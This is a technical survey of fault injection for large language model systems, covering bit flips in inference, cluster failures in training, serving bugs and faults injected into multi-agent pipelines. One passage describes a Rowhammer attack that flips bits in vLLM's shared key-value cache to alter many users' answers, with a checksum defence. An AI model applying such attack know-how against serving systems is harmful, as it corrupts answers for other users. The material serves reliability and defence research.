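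Flipping bit 30, the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number, silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits. But a 32-bit register can also hold two 16-bit numbers, and the highest exponent bit of the lower one is bit 14. The campaign didn't test bit 14, because it covered only every fourth bit from 0 to 28, plus bits 30 and 31.

The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Summarising a single passage took trillions of instructions, so Chai and colleagues used only one question or passage for each task. Most of their analysis still took 1,750 GPU-hours, although the models were smaller than those in the LLMFI campaign.

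### GoldenTransformer

*GoldenTransformer* (Howard, 2025) is a simpler open-source framework, also based on PyTorch and Hugging Face. It can flip bits in weights, add noise to activations or set them to zero, switch off parts of the attention mechanism, and corrupt the mask that controls which tokens the model can see. A severity setting determines how strong or frequent each fault is. Users can easily add their own faults. Many of the built-in ones don't correspond to a known hardware fault, and Howard acknowledges that the noise is artificial.

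The two demonstrations provide little evidence about text generation. In one, a small model classified 50 film reviews. In the other, Howard flipped mantissa bits in GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on 100 short lines of text. Perplexity on existing text measures how well the model predicts each token from the real tokens before it, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Faults in only one of the ten layers tested increased perplexity significantly. With ten tests at the usual 95% level, there is about a 40% chance of at least one such result even if the faults have no effect.

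| Injector | What it changes | What it misses | Largest model in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMFI | Activations, weights and the key-value cache | Crashes, errors inside a kernel | 8.5 billion weights |
| Chai and colleagues' version of NVBitFI | Inputs of machine instructions | Lasting faults in stored weights | 3.2 billion weights |
| GoldenTransformer | Activations, weights and attention | Crashes, errors inside a kernel | 117 million weights |

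### Where the findings agree and conflict

In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger tensor-level campaign, with more than 13 million injections in about 4,800 GPU-hours. They also found that the highest exponent bit was the most dangerous and that quantized models were more resilient than BF16 ones. Faults lowered scores by an average of 3.2% on tasks that require written answers, compared with 1.65% on multiple-choice questions.

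Weight faults did more harm than activation faults in their tests. A wrong weight corrupts the same column of the output for every token, while a wrong activation initially affects only one token. Huang and colleagues' results for the prefill stage fit this explanation.

Quantized models are not always resilient. In *Rotated Robustness*, a 2026 study of a small model with 8-bit weights, random flips in three out of every 10,000 weight bits caused a collapse in 26 of 500 trials. In most of the other trials, the model stayed close to normal. Replaying individual flips from some of the collapsed models revealed single bits that could cause the collapse alone. An average over a few dozen trials could easily miss these collapses.

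The studies disagree on which layers are most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues point to the last few blocks, but Chai and colleagues found the highest error rates in the first layer of the larger Llama model and in several early and middle layers of GPT-2. This may be partly because Huang and colleagues injected these faults only at the first token and counted wrong answers, while Chai and colleagues injected them throughout the run. The instruction-level results may also rest on very few cases. The 200 silent errors came from 18,000 runs, 3,000 on each of six models, which is a rate of about 1.1%. At this rate, the 5,000 runs per model in the layer experiment would produce only about 55 silent errors for each model, spread over 12 to 36 layers.

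Chai and colleagues found that the final layer, which scores each possible token and sits outside the blocks, was the most vulnerable. The main LLMFI campaign and Sun and colleagues missed this because they injected faults only inside the blocks.

Results on maths conflict in a similar way. Sun and colleagues found GSM8K the most vulnerable task, while Chai and colleagues found it one of the more resilient, though their result comes from a single problem that the model could reliably solve. Huang and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models resisted weight faults better on multiple-choice questions, because faults in unused experts have no effect. Sun and colleagues found that these models did slightly worse on such questions, because an error can change which experts later layers use. The two groups tested different models, so it is unclear which effect is usually larger.

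### Faults in a shared serving engine

Companies usually serve models through an engine that handles many requests together. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, injected faults into vLLM, a widely used open-source engine. If several requests start with the same instructions, vLLM stores the keys and values for that text once, in blocks of 16 tokens, and every request reads the same copy. They modified the function that runs the model so that it flips one bit in a shared block.

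In 2,400 trials with batches of 2 to 32 requests, flipping a bit changed between 20% and 92% of the answers, depending on the bit. The share didn't depend measurably on batch size, so larger batches had more changed answers. Requests with a different opening text were unaffected. The corrupted block stayed in the cache for the next 100 requests, and answers to the last of these were about as likely to change as answers to the first.

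Yamamoto and Matsuura focus mainly on Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory. They assume that the attacker can flip a chosen bit and that no error-correcting code stops it. Their defence computes a checksum for each block and verifies it before the block is reused. It detected all 120 injected flips and caused no measurable slowdown, although they tested speed with only one request at a time.

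Ordinary ECC corrects one flipped bit in a protected word and detects two. Sun and colleagues model memory faults by flipping two bits in a weight because ECC cannot correct them, but the hardware would normally report such an error instead of letting the model continue with the wrong weight.

### How to score a damaged answer

Flipping a bit in the cache changed up to 92% of answers in Yamamoto and Matsuura's vLLM tests, but barely affected accuracy in LLMFI. Much of this gap comes from the scoring, because Yamamoto and Matsuura counted every answer that differed from the fault-free one, even if it was still correct.

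Chai and colleagues also count any changed token as silent corruption. This is easy to measure, but it counts a harmless synonym the same as a wrong dose in medical advice. Harmless changes don't affect accuracy, but accuracy can understate the damage because faults sometimes turn wrong answers into right ones. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a fault spoils 40 of those answers but corrects 10 wrong ones. Accuracy falls by only three points, from 80% to 77%, although the fault ruined 5% of the correct answers. Sun and colleagues saw scores on one task rise under computation faults.

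Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, avoid this problem by starting only with correct answers. They measure *T*, the share that a fault changes, and *h*, the share that it makes wrong. The ratio *h*/*T* is then the share of changes that do harm. They flipped the highest mantissa bit of values in vLLM's shared cache while Qwen3-8B answered questions:

| Task | Changed (*T*) | Made wrong (*h*) | Harmful share of changes (*h*/*T*) |
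|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Faults change programming answers about 25 times as often as TriviaQA answers, but they produce wrong answers about equally often in both. A program can be written correctly in many ways, while a short factual answer has little room for harmless variation. The TriviaQA figure is somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected some reworded answers. When the researchers judged the answers themselves, the harmful share was 47%.

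Nearly all the harm occurred on questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without faults. Yamamoto and Matsuura identified these questions by sampling 16 answers to each one with no faults injected. In TriviaQA, such questions made up 11% of the total and accounted for all the harm. The choice of questions can therefore determine how much harm a study finds. Chai and colleagues used questions that the model consistently answered correctly, which probably makes faults look less harmful than they would be in ordinary use.

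Fluent wrong answers are the hardest to detect. Sun and colleagues separate distorted answers, such as endless repetition, from subtly wrong ones that read normally. On GSM8K, most wrong answers were subtle, except with weight faults in one of the two models. In another of Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests, the model had instructions to refuse medical questions. After some flips, it still began with a refusal but then suggested that a stiff neck might come from the user's pillow. A filter for broken text would miss this, as would one that only checked for a refusal at the start.

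### What remains untested

Testing faults under random sampling is one of the largest gaps, because LLMFI, Sun and colleagues, and Yamamoto and Matsuura all turned sampling off for their fault tests. One way to separate a fault's effects from random variation is to use the same random numbers in the clean and faulty runs. A small change in the probabilities then alters a token only if the random number falls near the boundary between two tokens. Another way is to run each task many times and compare the error rates. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a campaign with 8–13 clean runs and 15–25 faulty runs for each of 218 tasks.

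Fault injection during long reasoning is also largely unexplored. Yamamoto and Matsuura limited answers to 1,024 tokens and switched off the model's thinking mode. Sun and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made models more resilient on maths, because they could recover from a corrupted token. It is unclear whether this holds for much longer answers, which give the model more chances to correct itself but also more time for faults to occur and for a corrupted cache to do damage.

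Hooks are also limited to changing the values that pass between parts of a PyTorch model, and many production kernels fuse several operations without exposing the intermediate values. FlashAttention, where corruption began on some of ByteDance's defective GPUs, is one such kernel. Instruction-level injection can reach inside these kernels, but nobody has yet combined it with a busy serving engine.

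In such an engine, one hardware defect could affect many users at once, because the activations of a batch form a matrix with one row per request during decoding. A defect that corrupts the same columns in every row, as regularly spaced errors could, damages every user's answer. Yamamoto and Matsuura's cache flips don't test this. Clean comparisons are also hard to make. In their follow-up, just changing which requests shared a batch altered 11% of the programming answers, although none became wrong.

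Software bugs can cause symptoms similar to those of hardware faults. GRIEF, a testing tool described in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026), sends precisely timed groups of requests to the serving engines vLLM and SGLang. It found 15 vulnerabilities, including some that let one request silently contaminate another. GRIEF doesn't inject hardware faults, but its timed requests would be a realistic workload for an injector that does.

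The most important missing case is a defective circuit that keeps causing errors across requests. *ReaLM* (2025), which studies computation errors during text generation, leaves out permanent faults because they are "relatively straightforward to detect". But standard tests missed most of ByteDance's defective GPUs. *ReaLM* also places timing errors in the high-order bits, whereas Chang, Yin and Erez found them mostly in the low-order bits.

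Some newer work comes closer to simulating a lasting fault. The agent study flips two bits in one weight and leaves them wrong for every model call in a task, and Yamamoto and Matsuura's bit flips in the cache last across requests. But both corrupt a stored number, while a defective circuit can corrupt any number that passes through it. The training injector in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* already produces intermittent errors in matrix-multiply instructions, and text generation uses the same kind of instruction. Adapting it would mean keeping the same defect active while the engine serves thousands of different requests. It would also mean reloading the model's weights occasionally, to distinguish a bad circuit from a corrupted copy of the weights in memory.

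## How can network, machine and software failures of a whole cluster be reproduced?

Silent corruption caused only six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 records. Large jobs usually stop for more obvious reasons, such as a machine crash, a GPU memory failure, a broken network link or a program running out of memory. Engineers can imitate many of these failures by killing a process or cutting a connection. It is much harder to match how often and in what combinations they occur in a real cluster, or to recreate a software bug that produces wrong results without stopping the job.

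### What interrupts large training jobs

Meta's two training records, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (February 2026), sort unexpected interruptions by cause. The table lists the main causes. PCIe connects a server to its GPUs, drives and network cards.

| Cause | Llama 3, about 16,000 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
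| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| GPU main memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| PCIe device | Not listed | 122 (18.0%) |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| Timeout in communication between GPUs | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
| All causes | 419 | 678 |

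(The Llama 3 report prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%.)

The mix of failures changed greatly between the two jobs. Meta's engineers had fixed specific GPU problems and aggressively removed malfunctioning GPUs, while a firmware bug made drives fail more often. An injector weighted by the Llama 3 record would make faulty GPUs almost five times as large a share of failures as they were in the later job. The overall rate also fell, from about 3.9 to 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server.

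ByteDance's record is larger but sorts incidents by symptom. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, describe ByteRobust, the system that manages the company's training jobs. Over three months and 778,135 jobs, they counted 55,365 incidents of three kinds:

| Kind of incident | Share | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure, with a clear error message or exit code | 71.7% | CUDA errors (36.1%), overloaded CPUs (11.0%), exhausted CPU memory (10.1%) |
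| Implicit failure, with no clear sign of the cause | 11.0% | Hung jobs (9.9%), slowdowns (0.8%) |
| Manual restart to change code or data | 17.3% | |

Only 76 incidents involved an unavailable GPU. The table has no separate entry for exhausted GPU memory. That problem was common in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), which studied failures that users of open-source models reported on GitHub. Exhausted GPU memory accounted for 54 of the study's 79 memory-related crashes, although user reports can't provide a failure rate.

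The same symptom can have different causes. In a month of ByteDance jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, engineers traced 41 illegal memory accesses to user code and 21 to the infrastructure. They traced most hung jobs, 21 of 26, to the infrastructure. An injector that only produces the error message can't test whether a recovery system correctly chooses between replacing a machine and undoing a code change.

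Published failure rates also need checking before anyone puts them into an injector. Wan and colleagues cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for Llama 3, but that figure counts all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every four hours.

### How one stalled worker stops the rest

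Large jobs usually train synchronously, which means that every GPU must finish a step before any GPU can start the next. Wan and colleagues give an example with 16 machines, numbered 0 to 15. They hold four copies of a model, and each copy is a pipeline of four machines. The job hangs during the backward pass as follows:

1. Machine 15, the last in its pipeline, gets stuck while collecting parts of a tensor from several GPUs.
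2. Machines 12, 13 and 14, which hold the rest of that copy, wait to send or receive gradients.
3. Machines 0 to 11 finish their own backward passes and start combining gradients across the four copies. They then wait for the copy that never finishes.

All 16 machines have now stopped, and none reports an error. Without a special monitor, the job may sit idle for 30 or 60 minutes until the communication library times out. ByteRobust compares which function each machine is executing. Twelve machines are executing the same function, and the other four share a pipeline, so ByteRobust replaces all four without identifying the faulty one.

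A slow worker is harder to find because the job keeps running. If *t*ᵢ is the time GPU *i* needs for its calculations and *c* the time for exchanging gradients, a data-parallel step takes roughly

max(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) + *c*.

If a step normally takes 20 seconds and one GPU needs an extra 10, the step takes 30 seconds on every GPU. On 16,000 GPUs, that wastes about 44 GPU-hours per step. Every machine slows down by the same amount, so comparing their speeds doesn't show which GPU is slow. Meta's diagnostic tool measures how long each GPU spends in joint communication. The slow GPU starts communicating last and waits least, so its time is the shortest.

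### What engineers can inject

| Method | What it imitates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a process | A crashed program or machine | Damaged hardware that fails again after a restart |
| Pause or slow a process | A hung or slow worker | The physical cause, such as overheating |
| Delay or drop network traffic | A faulty link or switch | Effects that appear only under heavy traffic |
| Write a false GPU error to the system log | The alarm | The GPU's actual misbehaviour |
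| Fill memory or disk | Exhausted resources | The bug or workload that used them up |
| Change code or settings | A software fault | Bugs that depend on rare timing |

Killing processes is the simplest method. *FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) used it on eight GPUs to compare eight recovery methods across seven ways of dividing up training. In six of these setups, a single crash stopped the whole job. Keeping a copy of the checkpoint in another worker's memory slowed training by 3.7% to 176%, depending on the setup.

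One FailBench result depends on a delay that is unrealistic for sudden failures. A "just-in-time" checkpoint saves the model only after a warning that a worker is about to stop, and FailBench delays each crash long enough for the save to finish. This is a fair test for a rented machine that the cloud provider reclaims with notice, but a GPU that fails without warning would leave no time to save anything.

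Network faults require more care to inject in GPU clusters than in ordinary software. General tools can delay or drop packets as they pass through a server's operating system, but GPU clusters mostly use RDMA, which moves data directly between the memories of different machines, bypassing the operating system. An injector therefore has to act in the network card, the switch or the communication library to affect training traffic. Chaos Mesh, a general-purpose injector, also doesn't represent training steps or pipelines, as Aljbab and Barrak point out, so it doesn't report how a fault affected training.

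False error reports test whether the monitoring system reacts correctly. ByteRobust, for example, monitors the system log for NVIDIA's numbered GPU errors and immediately replaces a machine that reports an unavailable GPU. But the GPU in such a test is healthy, so the test doesn't show how the job handles a real failure.

In the largest published test of this kind at Meta, about 1,500 injected failures each hung a training job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* reports that the diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and included it in a short list of suspects in the rest. The jobs ran on hundreds of GPUs, so the figure may not hold for much larger jobs. It also doesn't cover slow workers.

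How long an injected fault lasts matters as much as its type. Across 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine resolved 32.5% of failures, retrying resolved 22.7%, and undoing a code change resolved 9.2%. An injector should therefore include faults that last until a machine is removed, faults that disappear on restart, and faults that last until a code change is undone.

Serving clusters suffer the same hardware failures. According to *LUMEN* (2026), a paper on recovery in such clusters, losing one worker stops the whole group of GPUs that share a model. The failed worker also loses its key-value cache, so the cluster has to recompute the cached data for users' conversations. *LUMEN* assumes that every failure requires reloading the model, which is reasonable for a dead machine but overstates the disruption from a link that recovers within seconds.

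### Software bugs that silently corrupt training

*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a bug in a ByteDance job training a vision-language model on about a thousand GPUs. After more than 3,000 steps, an alert reported an unusual gradient. Experts spent five days switching features on and off without finding the cause.

The cause was a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on the order in which parallel threads run. It had been in PyTorch for seven years, in the kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table, which stores one row of numbers for each token. The faulty code ran only when the kernel received at most 3,072 token indices, and only certain rare token patterns made it corrupt a few rows. At step 3,081, the loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001.

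OpGuard is a debugger rather than an injector. It compares the faulty run with a reference run that should give the same results, such as a repeat of the same job or an older version of the code. It calculates a 32-bit fingerprint of the input and output tensors at each major operation, then finds the first operation where the two runs differ. Each bit of the fingerprint records whether the number of 1s in that position across the tensor is odd or even. A single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, but two identical changes cancel out, and swapping two rows has no effect.

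Before using OpGuard, as with SDCHunter, engineers have to make the training program largely deterministic, but they deliberately let the timing of individual threads vary. If timing changes the result, Zhou and colleagues treat that as a bug. Finding the faulty embedding kernel with OpGuard took 15 minutes.

ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 production failures, 18 caused by software or settings and two by hardware. The two runs being compared already differed at the first step in 13 cases, and at the second step in one. In the other six, which were four race conditions and the two hardware faults, the difference appeared later. Engineers used OpGuard only after simpler methods had failed, so these cases are examples of difficult bugs and don't show how common each type is.

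Bugs that show up at the first step would be easy to inject. The fixes were typically under ten lines long, so an engineer could build a collection of realistic faults by reversing past fixes one at a time. Race conditions are harder because the injector must also recreate the trigger and the timing. When Zhou and colleagues used a tracer that repeatedly made the GPUs synchronise, four of the 20 bugs could no longer be reproduced. An injector that adds a lot of instrumentation could hide the fault it injects in the same way.

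The most faithful way to reproduce the embedding bug would be to put the old kernel back and train on data with the rare token patterns. A simpler imitation would corrupt a few embedding rows on one GPU whenever those patterns appeared. This would be enough to test a detector, but not a debugger that has to find the faulty code.

### Software bugs that silently degrade answers

In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three bugs that had made its Claude models give worse answers over the previous weeks. Each would need a different kind of injector:

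| Bug | What happened | What an injector would need |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer contexts | Two groups of servers, and a rule that keeps sending the same user to the wrong group |
| Wrong setting | Unsuitable tokens occasionally got a high probability, such as Thai characters in English answers | Rare changes to token probabilities on one type of hardware |
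| Compiler bug | A fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results | The original compiler and code, run with many batch sizes |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's next requests were likely to go there too.

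An injector with the right average rate could still fail to reproduce this pattern. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server. If each request is routed independently, a user who sends 50 requests has a 33% chance of at least one being misrouted, but will rarely have more than one or two. If users always stay on the same server, 0.8% of them have every request misrouted and the rest have none. The second pattern is much worse for the people affected and easier to miss in an overall average.

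The compiler bug depended on an interaction between two pieces of code. A workaround from December 2024 hid it until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size, the surrounding operations and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

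A bug can also depend on what a user did earlier. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a change to its programming tool that was meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions left idle for more than an hour. Instead, the tool deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasons for its earlier decisions. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. A test can trigger this fault only if it leaves a session idle for more than an hour, or simulates the delay, and then continues for several turns.

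### A draft method for testing monitors

Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection*, proposes a way to test whether a monitoring system notices degraded answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Send traffic at a constant rate for at least five minutes and measure the normal average and variation of a quality indicator, such as the rate of refusals.
2. Introduce one fault at a recorded time, and check that its effect is within 10% of the intended size.
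3. Wait for an alarm or for a time limit to expire.
4. Remove the fault and wait until the monitor has returned to normal.
5. Repeat at least 20 times for each combination of fault type, size, time pattern and traffic level.

The tester reports the share of faults detected, the median and 95th-percentile detection delay, and the number of false alarms. Another procedure searches for the smallest fault the monitor reliably detects.

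The document is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and they carry a notice that they should be cited only as "work in progress". The first version, by one independent author, appeared in August 2026 and expires on 12 February 2027.

Gaikwad's draft deliberately leaves open how to produce the faults. Any method is acceptable if it changes the indicator by the stated amount, so a monitor could do well on artificial faults and still miss real ones. The draft also requires constant traffic within a trial and normally allows one fault at a time, whereas Anthropic's 2025 incident involved three overlapping bugs and a load-balancing change that made one of them worse.

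Testing is also slow because each trial's time limit must be at least 20 times the period over which the monitor averages its data. With a five-minute average, a trial in which the fault goes undetected lasts at least 100 minutes. If every trial took 100 minutes, running 20 at each of the four recommended traffic levels would take 133 hours for one fault of one size, not counting the pauses between trials.

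### Simultaneous and cascading failures

Most injectors introduce one fault at a time because the result is easy to interpret. With several faults, it can be hard to tell which one caused a problem. Testing combinations also quickly becomes impractical. A cluster of 10,000 machines has about 50 million possible pairs of machines, and the effect of each pair failing may depend on the delay between the two failures.

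Real failures can share a cause, so drawing faults independently at random doesn't reproduce them well. ByteRobust calculates how many spare machines to keep ready as if machines failed independently, which gives four spares for 1,024 machines. If one of those 1,024 machines fails per day on average, the chance of 32 independent failures on the same day is about 10⁻³⁶, but one broken network switch can take out 32 machines at once. Wan and colleagues therefore added switch failures to their recovery tests separately, with a weight of 1% that they assumed rather than measured.

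Even independent failures overlap more often as a cluster grows. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* estimates one failure every 18 minutes at that scale, with up to ten minutes to restart the whole job. If failures arrive at random with an average interval *M* and recovery takes time *R*, the chance of another failure during recovery is

1 − e^(−*R*/*M*).

For *R* = 10 and *M* = 18 minutes, this is 43%. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a ten-minute recovery would have a 6% chance of interruption. In a test cluster of eight servers with the same failure rate per server, the chance would be about one in 8,000. The small cluster would therefore almost never run the code that handles a failure during recovery unless somebody injected the second fault.

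In a cascade, one failure causes another. FailBench includes "cascading" crashes, but its injector kills workers on a fixed schedule, so the second crash happens no matter how well the system handles the first. A realistic injector would have to respond to the state of the cluster, for example by breaking a link only if a GPU overheats. It would also have to include repairs that cause new problems. At ByteDance, a diagnostic tool once removed a setting that kept the GPUs' clock frequency constant, and the GPUs slowed down.

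### What a small test cluster cannot show

Aljbab and Barrak expect some of their results from eight GPUs, such as which training setups stop after a crash, to hold at larger scales, but they don't expect the measured overheads to. Overheads can grow with the number of GPUs. At Meta, connecting the GPUs after a restart took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Failure rates are also hard to extrapolate. The rate per server in Meta's 32,000-GPU job would give one failure every 50 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, rather than one every 18 minutes.

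Some effects hardly exist in a small cluster. When tens of thousands of GPUs training Llama 3 stopped or started work together, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts. A smaller test may also leave out the faulty component. Zhou and colleagues used 512 machines to try to reproduce a failure from a 1,024-machine run, but it didn't reappear because the faulty machine was not among the 512.

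ByteDance reduces this problem by replaying a failed job on smaller groups of machines with fewer copies of the model, while dividing each copy among GPUs as in the original job. This preserves the communication within each copy, but not the traffic among all the copies.

Meta has also emulated training on 100,000 GPUs using ordinary processors, which are much easier to obtain. The emulator skips most of the arithmetic and passes on only the shapes of the tensors, while the control software runs as usual. In the emulation, the procedure for agreeing which parts of the cluster were healthy took nine seconds at full scale. Engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds before the GPUs arrived, and the real cluster later showed the same delay. But the emulator can't find problems in GPU code, so a bug that depends on both that code and the full scale would still appear first in the real training run.

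## Can a model's own mistakes be injected as faults?

Language models misread questions, reason badly and invent facts even when the hardware works correctly. In 2024, Yu and colleagues called for injectors that imitate these failures. Several injectors for AI agents have appeared since, but nearly all insert a wrong output instead of causing the model to make a mistake.

### Causing a mistake or inserting one

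To make a model produce its own mistake, an engineer would have to know why it gets a particular question wrong and reproduce that cause. These causes are poorly understood, so researchers usually give the model a misleading instruction instead. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach with inserting errors directly. Its AutoTransform method rewrites an agent's role description so that the agent makes errors that are hard to notice. Its AutoInject method leaves the agent unchanged, but intercepts its messages and replaces a chosen share of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

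Only AutoInject controls the number and type of errors. An agent told to put errors in 20% of its lines may produce more, fewer or none. AutoTransform's effect also depended on how well the model followed instructions, so using it to compare models would partly measure that ability. AutoTransform lowered the average score by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and by 18.2 points with the more capable GPT-4o. AutoInject lowered it by 12.1 and 11.3 points, respectively.

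Inserting a wrong output is easy because agents exchange text, which software can change as it passes between components. The engineer knows exactly what changed and can insert the same error again. As with other injected faults, the test can't show how often such mistakes occur in practice.

### Altering a model's responses in transit

AgentChaos, which Gou Tan, Zhensu Sun and colleagues presented in a paper for the ASE 2026 software engineering conference, changes responses between the model and the agent. Agents usually reach a model over the web protocol HTTP. AgentChaos replaces the function that handles this exchange, so it can alter a response before the agent's program reads it, without any change to the agent's code. It has six basic fault types:

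| Fault | What the agent receives | Real problem it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A server error message | An overloaded server |
| Timeout | No response in time | Network congestion |
| Empty | A response with no content | A safety filter |
| Truncation | A response cut off at 30% of its length | A token limit or a lost connection |
| Corruption | Garbled characters | An encoding error |
| Schema | Data in the wrong format | A parsing error |

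Each fault can affect the text or a tool call. It can occur once, at every call, at the first three calls, or with a 30% chance at each call. These options give 48 configurations, and AgentChaos adds 8 combined faults and 9 tests of position, for a total of 65. IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* repository includes a check that excludes tasks in which the fault never occurred.

The researchers tested five agent systems with four models. The table shows how much the faults lowered the success rate on the HumanEval programming problems, in percentage points averaged over the fault configurations.

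| Agent system | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Seed-1.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (a pipeline of agents) | 46.5 | 49.3 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| MAD (agents that debate) | 17.7 | 18.3 | 19.1 | 24.2 |
| AutoGen (two agents in conversation) | 15.4 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| EvoMAC (agents that revise repeatedly) | 19.9 | 23.5 | 20.6 | 18.5 |

The fifth system, a single agent called Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points, but on a different benchmark.

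MapCoder was the most vulnerable system with all four models, but EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other three. The table therefore doesn't support the project page's conclusion that the ranking of the systems is identical for all four models.

Truncation did the most damage. A shortened response can look complete, whereas a server error is obvious and usually leads to a retry. According to the AgentChaos package page, existing diagnosis methods identified truncation in only 4.3% of cases. A single fault early in a pipeline lowered its success rate by up to 84 percentage points. AgentChaosBench, a separate project described in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), provides 275 recorded runs, with and without faults, for testing diagnosis methods.

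Most of AgentChaos's faults imitate problems in delivering a response, but a mistaken model usually delivers a wrong answer that is complete and in the right format. Only two of the 65 configurations come close to imitating such a mistake, by replacing the details of a tool call with wrong or ambiguous values.

### Faults in messages between agents

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, altered messages after one agent had written them and before the next agent received them. They used 100 tasks, including web shopping, software repair and office work, with three models and three ways of organising the agents:

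- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to an agent that decides.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor delegates the task, then checks the worker's evidence and decides.
- **Flat:** the same as sequential, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

In the main experiment, the injector either blocked the request to the worker or interfered with the worker's evidence. The evidence could be lost, late, outdated or incomplete, or it could contain false content. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault reached its target, 80.2% failed. With faults, the flat system completed 53.0% of its runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential system and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

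Some of these failed runs gave correct answers. The scoring could also require supporting evidence, and one run gave the expected answer but failed because three pieces of evidence were missing.

About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate warning. The share was 76.2% for incomplete evidence, 26.3% for false content and zero for lost or late evidence, so agents detect a missing message more easily than a wrong one.

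The flat system's advantage would probably disappear if the worker itself made the mistake. In the experiment, the worker's direct copy bypassed the injector and stayed correct, but a worker that misread a web page would put the same mistake in both copies. The results support this. The flat system's success rate was within 0.7 points of the others' when the fault hit an earlier message, before the two paths separated, and no run succeeded when the same fault reached every path.

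The researchers also injected faults into the network itself. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept false content in these tests. Networks use checksums and resend damaged data, so false content in an agent's message is much more likely to come from software or a model.

It is unclear what share of injected faults should be message faults. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies 2.6% of the problems that developers reported as communication problems, such as lost or badly formatted messages. This percentage is not a failure rate, and developers are less likely to report silent mistakes. Still, a fault profile made up mainly of lost messages would probably be unrealistic.

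### Imitating hallucinations with another model

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to imitating a model's own mistakes. It injects 15 types of fault by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs, or duplicating and misdirecting messages. To imitate a hallucination, it passes an agent's output to a second model, GPT-5-mini, which replaces correct facts with plausible false ones, deletes words such as "likely", or adds invented reasoning steps. Other faults give an agent an impossible plan, the wrong tool or an incomplete memory of the conversation.

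They tested three systems. In MetaGPT, agents write a program in a fixed sequence. In Table-Critic, a judge checks answers to questions about tables and sends wrong ones back for correction. In Camel, two agents shop on a simulated website. The robustness score is the share of tasks solved without faults that the system also solves with them:

| System and fault | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
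| MetaGPT, hallucination | 45.3% | 23.3% |
| MetaGPT, impossible plan | 55.9% | 43.8% |
| Table-Critic, conflicting roles for one agent | 79.3% | 91.1% |
| Table-Critic, blind trust | 6.3% | 70.6% |

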